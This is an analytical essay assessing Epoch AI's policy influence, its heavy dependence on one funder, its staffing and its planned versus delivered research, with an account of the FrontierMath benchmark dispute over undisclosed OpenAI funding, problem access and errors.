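The 2023 column is approximate, partly because Epoch rounded some of the 2024 figures down, but the audience was clearly small. Epoch had perhaps 700 newsletter subscribers in the year when the British government used its graphs in a paper for an international summit. The number of readers is therefore a poor guide to influence on policy, since a few civil servants can affect policy more than 50,000 students can. The 16-fold growth in website users between 2023 and 2025 is a poor guide too, because Epoch doesn't report how many of them work in government.

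Epoch's counts of mentions don't show whether attention to it rose or fell. For 2024 it reported more than 200 notable mentions in media and reports. For 2025 it reported 107 and described this as twice the 2024 number, which would put 2024 at about 54. Epoch may have adopted a stricter definition of "notable", but it doesn't mention one.

Individual examples from 2024 show stronger influence than those from 2023. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, cited Epoch's data, and the Congressional Budget Office discussed Epoch's report on whether AI scaling could continue until 2030. Tamay Besiroglu also joined the writing group of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, led by Daniel Privitera of the KIRA Center. He was helping to write an assessment for governments, which is closer involvement than anything Epoch documented for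 2023.

### What testimonials can show

The testimonials in Epoch's first few impact reports are mostly general praise. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher, called Epoch "one of the coolest" research organizations for understanding trends in machine learning. Nat Friedman's account of checking Epoch's notebooks appears in the reports for both 2023 and 2024. For 2025, Epoch surveyed users of its work about how it had helped them and published ten answers, several of which describe a specific use.

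Philip Fox of the KIRA Center said that a report on Germany's AI compute strategy relied heavily on Epoch's database of GPU clusters and informed conversations with senior German policymakers. He did not describe any effect on policy beyond those conversations. Luke Muehlhauser said that Coefficient Giving often took numbers from Epoch for an analysis of AI timelines meant to inform its grantmaking. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind said that the company used a method from a joint paper with Epoch to understand its internal models, and that this supported a wide variety of decisions.

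These answers are good evidence that respondents used Epoch's work in these ways. They don't show how common such uses are, because Epoch chose which answers to print and didn't report how many people it had asked or how many found its work unhelpful. Coefficient Giving is also Epoch's main funder and Google DeepMind is a paying client, so neither is a disinterested outsider. Their accounts may still be accurate, since a funder has good reason to use research it has paid for.

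### Influence without recommendations

Epoch AI's neutrality makes its influence on policy harder to demonstrate. It says it doesn't lobby or recommend policies, though it may point out their consequences. For example, it might estimate how many developers a compute threshold would affect, and note that the threshold would have to rise to keep that number small.

A group that campaigns for a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP can at least point to a law that contains that number. Epoch doesn't campaign for a particular threshold, so its influence can't be judged this way. A government that reads its estimates and leaves its threshold unchanged may have used them as carefully as one that raises it.

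Epoch's neutrality probably makes officials more willing to use its data. In the 2025 survey, Abi Olvera of the Golden Gate Institute for AI said that all camps trusted Epoch, at least in federal policy circles in Washington, because people didn't see it as having "motivated reasoning". An organization that took sides might get more credit for particular laws but lose some of that trust.

Epoch made one request in its 2023 work, arguing in the opinion piece *Please Report Your Compute* that the compute used to train AI models should be made public. It did not ask for legislation. Biden's executive order later that year required companies to report only to the government, and Epoch doesn't claim any part in the order.

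## Money, staff, and plans compared with results

In February 2023, Epoch AI requested $6.07 million for the two years from October 2023 to September 2025, with about $2.64 million for the first year and $3.42 million for the second. Within about three months, it had more than the full amount.

### One donor gave almost everything

In February 2023, Open Philanthropy gave Epoch $188,558 for "worldview investigations", its term for research into the big questions behind its grantmaking. In April, it gave another $6,922,565 for general support, about $850,000 more than Epoch had requested for the two years combined. Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about advanced AI, gave $100,000 in March.

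These are the only gifts from 2023 on Epoch's list of funders, which includes donations of $70,000 or more. They add up to $7,211,123, and Open Philanthropy's share is

7,111,123 / 7,211,123 ≈ 98.6%.

Epoch also received several small donations, but even another $200,000 from individuals would only have lowered the share to 96%.

Epoch AI disclosed in its 2023 report that the $7 million came from Open Philanthropy and that it expected the money to last until September 2025. Open Philanthropy gave another $4.1 million in April 2024, well before then, and Epoch spent only about $3 million that year. Epoch had enough money, but it would have been in serious trouble if this one funder had withdrawn its support.

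### Staff and mentorship

It's hard to tell how much Epoch grew in 2023, because it published two staff counts for the start of the year. The web version of the 2022 report gives 9 FTE, and the full PDF gives 11. Epoch aimed to hire two to four people in 2024 and reach 14 to 16 FTE, so it must have had about 12 at the end of 2023. That would be growth of a third from 9 FTE, or less than a tenth from 11.

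The hires Epoch named were David Owen, a senior researcher who also took on management, and Robi Rahman, a data scientist. Several contractors joined to enlarge the database. Epoch ran its two mentorship programs that year, but it didn't report how many people took part or what they did afterward.

### Plans and outcomes over two years

The table below compares the plans in Epoch's reports for 2022 and 2023 with what followed.

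| Plan | Outcome |
|---|---|
| **For 2023** | |
| The Direct Approach | Appeared in 2023 |
| *Please Report Your Compute* | Appeared in 2023 |
| Paper on algorithmic progress in language models | Appeared in 2024 |
| Project on fine-tuning | A closely related paper appeared in August 2024 |
| **For 2024** | |
| 24 to 30 research outputs | 20 major releases and 14 short "data insights" |
| 14 to 16 FTE | Ten hires, so probably exceeded |
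| One or two new funders | Several new clients and a small new donor |
| Comprehensive data on models trained with the most compute | A separate database of models above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP |
| Database of innovations in machine learning | No sign of it in the reports for 2024 or 2025 |
| Model of AI and economic growth | Appeared in March 2025 as GATE |

Epoch finished most of what it planned, though often late. The paper on algorithmic progress was already far along in 2023, since the British government cited its unpublished results that October.

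The fine-tuning project probably became Barnett's *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024). Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialized dataset. Barnett used five datasets, including mathematics papers and the genome of a house cat, to estimate how far general pretraining can replace specialized data, and found that this varied a lot between datasets. Barnett had originally wanted to vary the size of the model too, but that would have required more training runs than the budget allowed. The results therefore can't safely be extended to the largest commercial models, where they would have been most useful for Epoch's forecasts.

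Epoch AI published 20 major releases in 2024, at least four short of its target for outputs. Adding its 14 data insights brings the total to 34, which is above the target. But a data insight is a brief analysis of a single graph, and Epoch had no such category when it set the target, so the count without them is fairer. In 2025, reports and papers fell by 30% to 14, while Epoch published 38 data insights and 40 issues of a weekly newsletter. Epoch explained that it published shorter pieces because its readers were busy and the industry moved fast. That is a sensible reason, but the change makes the total number of outputs even less informative than it was in 2023.

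Epoch's goal of comprehensive data on large models is hard to check because it didn't define "comprehensive". In 2024 it added over 1,200 models to its data but only a little over 170 estimates of training compute, so many of the new entries probably lack the figure Epoch most wants to track.

### The growth model arrived late

Epoch worked on its model of AI and economic growth throughout 2023. It planned to release the model in 2024 after review and testing, but was still working on it at the end of that year. Epoch released the model in March 2025 as GATE ("Growth and AI Transition Endogenous"), with the paper and interactive version it had promised.

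*GATE* (2025) simulates an economy that invests part of its output in chips and in research on hardware and algorithms, which increases its stock of effective compute. The compute used for training determines which tasks AI can do, and the compute used for running the models determines how many "digital workers" are available to do them. Output then rises, and the economy can invest more in AI. Epoch had wanted to model investment more realistically than an earlier model by Tom Davidson did. GATE makes it costly to expand chip production or other capital quickly, and users can choose to include uncertainty about how much compute full automation would take.

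In GATE, a planner chooses all investment to maximize people's consumption over time. In reality, competing companies make these investments, and they may spend too little on research whose benefits go to others, or too much when racing each other. An optional setting deals with underinvestment in research, but the model has no competing companies. It also leaves out the supply of training data, although Epoch had published prominent forecasts that text would run short. The model assumes that workers who lose a task to AI either all move to other tasks or all leave the workforce.

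Such simplifications are normal in a first version, and *GATE* has a long section on them. But Epoch wanted governments and academics to adopt the model as a standard tool, and in January 2026 Epoch still listed calibrating it with real-world data as future work. Until someone does that, GATE is useful for seeing which assumptions lead to explosive growth, but it shouldn't be treated as a forecast.

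### Weaknesses that Epoch named as goals

In setting its goals for 2024, Epoch conceded weaknesses in funding, senior recruitment, and project management and review. Recruitment in general went well that year, but keeping people was harder. Epoch reported ten hires and 77% growth, which fits a rise from 13 people to as many as 23. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), Jaime Sevilla wrote that associate director Tamay Besiroglu and three other employees had left to start Mechanize, a company that creates data for automating work with AI. Epoch had hoped to have 27 full-time employees by the end of 2025 if fundraising went well, but it had 21. It raised $10.3 million from donors and clients that year, after seeking up to $10 million over two years, so a lack of money probably wasn't what caused the shortfall.

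Progress on funding depends on whether one counts donors or dollars. The next table uses the donations on Epoch's list of funders:

| Year | Open Philanthropy (later Coefficient Giving) | Other listed donors | Main funder's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $7.11 million | $0.10 million | 99% |
| 2024 | $4.13 million | $0.08 million | 98% |
| 2025 | $8.57 million | $1.39 million | 86% |
| 2026, to October | $26.07 million | $0.65 million | 98% |

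The 2025 figures leave out a grant from Schmidt Sciences, for which Epoch gives no amount. Epoch clearly met its goal when measured by the number of donors. Sentinel Bio, a new donor, gave $80,000 in September 2024, and five more donors whose amounts are published followed over the next two years. But except in 2025, their gifts barely changed Epoch's dependence on its main funder.

The table also leaves out paid work, because Epoch AI names its clients but not what they pay. Epoch raised about $7 million in 2024, of which the listed donations account for $4.2 million. The remaining $2.8 million came from clients and small donors, though Epoch may also have counted some gifts that it dates to January 2025. Commissioned work was therefore probably the main way Epoch diversified its income. In its 2023 report, Epoch had written that new funders might include "stakeholders aligned with our core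 mission" who would pay for particular projects, and OpenAI later became one of them.

### FrontierMath

In November 2024, Epoch announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult, mostly unpublished math problems that it had created with more than 70 mathematicians. OpenAI had commissioned it, but Epoch didn't say so at the time.

The terms are in Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published the following January. OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had paid for and could see them and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch was still finalizing. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it couldn't show the problems to other companies without OpenAI's written permission. It also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly, which it requested before the November announcement and received only shortly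 before December 20, when OpenAI announced its o3 model. As Fortune (2025) reported, o3 scored just over 25% in OpenAI's demonstration, while earlier models had scored less than 2%.

A contractor on the project then complained on LessWrong, in a post called *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many of the mathematicians hadn't known who was paying or who could see their work. Besiroglu replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funder, and that Epoch had "made a mistake" and should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians. But Epoch later said the contract had allowed it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, and Sevilla wrote in June that Epoch had told only those who asked.

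The secrecy mattered to contributors partly because a company can benefit from a benchmark without training on it. If OpenAI can run the problems whenever it likes, it can test many small experimental models and keep the changes that raise the score. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to use the problems for training, but that agreement didn't rule out such testing. Some commenters thought mathematicians who had hoped to help warn the world about dangerous AI might have helped speed up its development instead. OpenAI staff said they hadn't used the problems to guide o3's development, but outsiders couldn't verify this.

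In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer argued that the 50 problems with secret solutions offered little protection, because OpenAI would have the problem statements and could pay mathematicians to solve them. He also thought a company competing to dominate a market might gain from a lie even if people later discovered it, and he predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently.

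He was right that the safeguard was weak but too pessimistic about the assessment. In April 2025, Epoch tested the public version of o3 and found that it solved about 10% of the problems, well below OpenAI's figure, as Crouse reported in *OpenAI's o3* (2025). OpenAI had used a version of o3 with more computing power, and the two tests used different sets of problems, so the gap isn't evidence that OpenAI cheated. But Epoch did publish a result that was awkward for a client, which is some evidence of its editorial independence.

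FrontierMath also exposed problems with review, which Epoch had promised in its 2023 report to improve. At one point, Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and cautiously estimated that 10% had errors. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. In Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, released that June, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed another 12, or 42% altogether. Research-level mathematics is hard to check, and Epoch disclosed the errors prominently once it found them. But its cautious estimate was too low by a factor of four, and people had been using the benchmark to compare AI models for a year and a half.

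### Should Epoch take commissions?

One reader on LessWrong used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate that a benchmark like FrontierMath would cost $400,000 to $2 million, or about an eighth to two-thirds of everything Epoch spent in 2024. Epoch said it had approached several potential funders before it reached an agreement with OpenAI. Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot, which Epoch didn't mention when it reprinted his praise in the 2024 report. Without a commercial sponsor, the benchmark might have been much smaller or never have existed.

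Epoch also argues that clients help it choose useful questions and give feedback that improves its work. It says it charges at least as much as industry consultants, to avoid subsidizing its clients, and spends the profits mainly on free public research. Much of the commissioned work is public too. Google DeepMind paid for a report on what AI might look like in 2030 and for a paper whose method Epoch later used in its Capabilities Index. A group with several clients can also survive losing one, whereas in 2023 Epoch couldn't have replaced Open Philanthropy.

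Some clients pay Epoch to examine their own products. In 2025, xAI and Google DeepMind commissioned evaluations of their models' mathematical abilities. Epoch had a reason to keep these clients happy that a university department with no contract wouldn't have, though its evaluations may have been perfectly honest. Coefficient Giving, as a grantmaker, can also influence research, but it has no model to sell that would benefit from a good score. Epoch also invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks because it expects them to do well in the scenarios where its work matters most, but these stocks also give it a financial interest in the growth of the industry it measures.

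After the FrontierMath dispute, Epoch promised to tell all contributors about industry funding and data access before they agree to take part, and to disclose both publicly. In June 2025 it also said it would keep ownership of future benchmarks and offer AI companies equal access to them. It now publishes a list of funders and clients and a statement on conflicts of interest. The promise of equal access didn't apply to Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a harder set of 50 problems that OpenAI had already commissioned. However, in September 2026 Epoch launched a public benchmark of 68 unsolved math problems, which gives every developer the same access.

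These rules deal well with secrecy, which was the worst part of the FrontierMath affair. They don't remove the conflict of interest, and readers can't judge its size without knowing how much each client pays. If Epoch published even rough ranges, readers could tell whether OpenAI provides 2% of its income or 20%.

### Epoch's position in late 2026

Epoch got its own board when it became legally independent from Rethink Priorities. In January 2026 the board had four members: Sevilla, Ajeya Cotra, Maria de la Lama and Tom Davidson, who was Epoch's early adviser from Open Philanthropy.

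In October 2026, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $22,732,096 for general support, more than three times its large 2023 grant and enough to cover about four and a half years of spending at the 2025 level. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, another donor with an interest in AI risk, gave $451,000 the same month. The larger grant provides a good deal of financial security and should make it easier for Epoch to turn down a client with unacceptable terms. But it also leaves Epoch dependent on its main funder, which has now provided about 96% of all the donations with published amounts on Epoch's list since 2022.

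Epoch has since moved well beyond the databases and reports of 2023. In November 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) announced a tool that tracks AI chip imports by country, a test in which an AI model built working attacks on the Firefox browser, and a record score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the Capabilities Index. Epoch's paying clients that year included OpenAI, Google DeepMind, and the EU AI Office, which supervises both companies under the AI Act.
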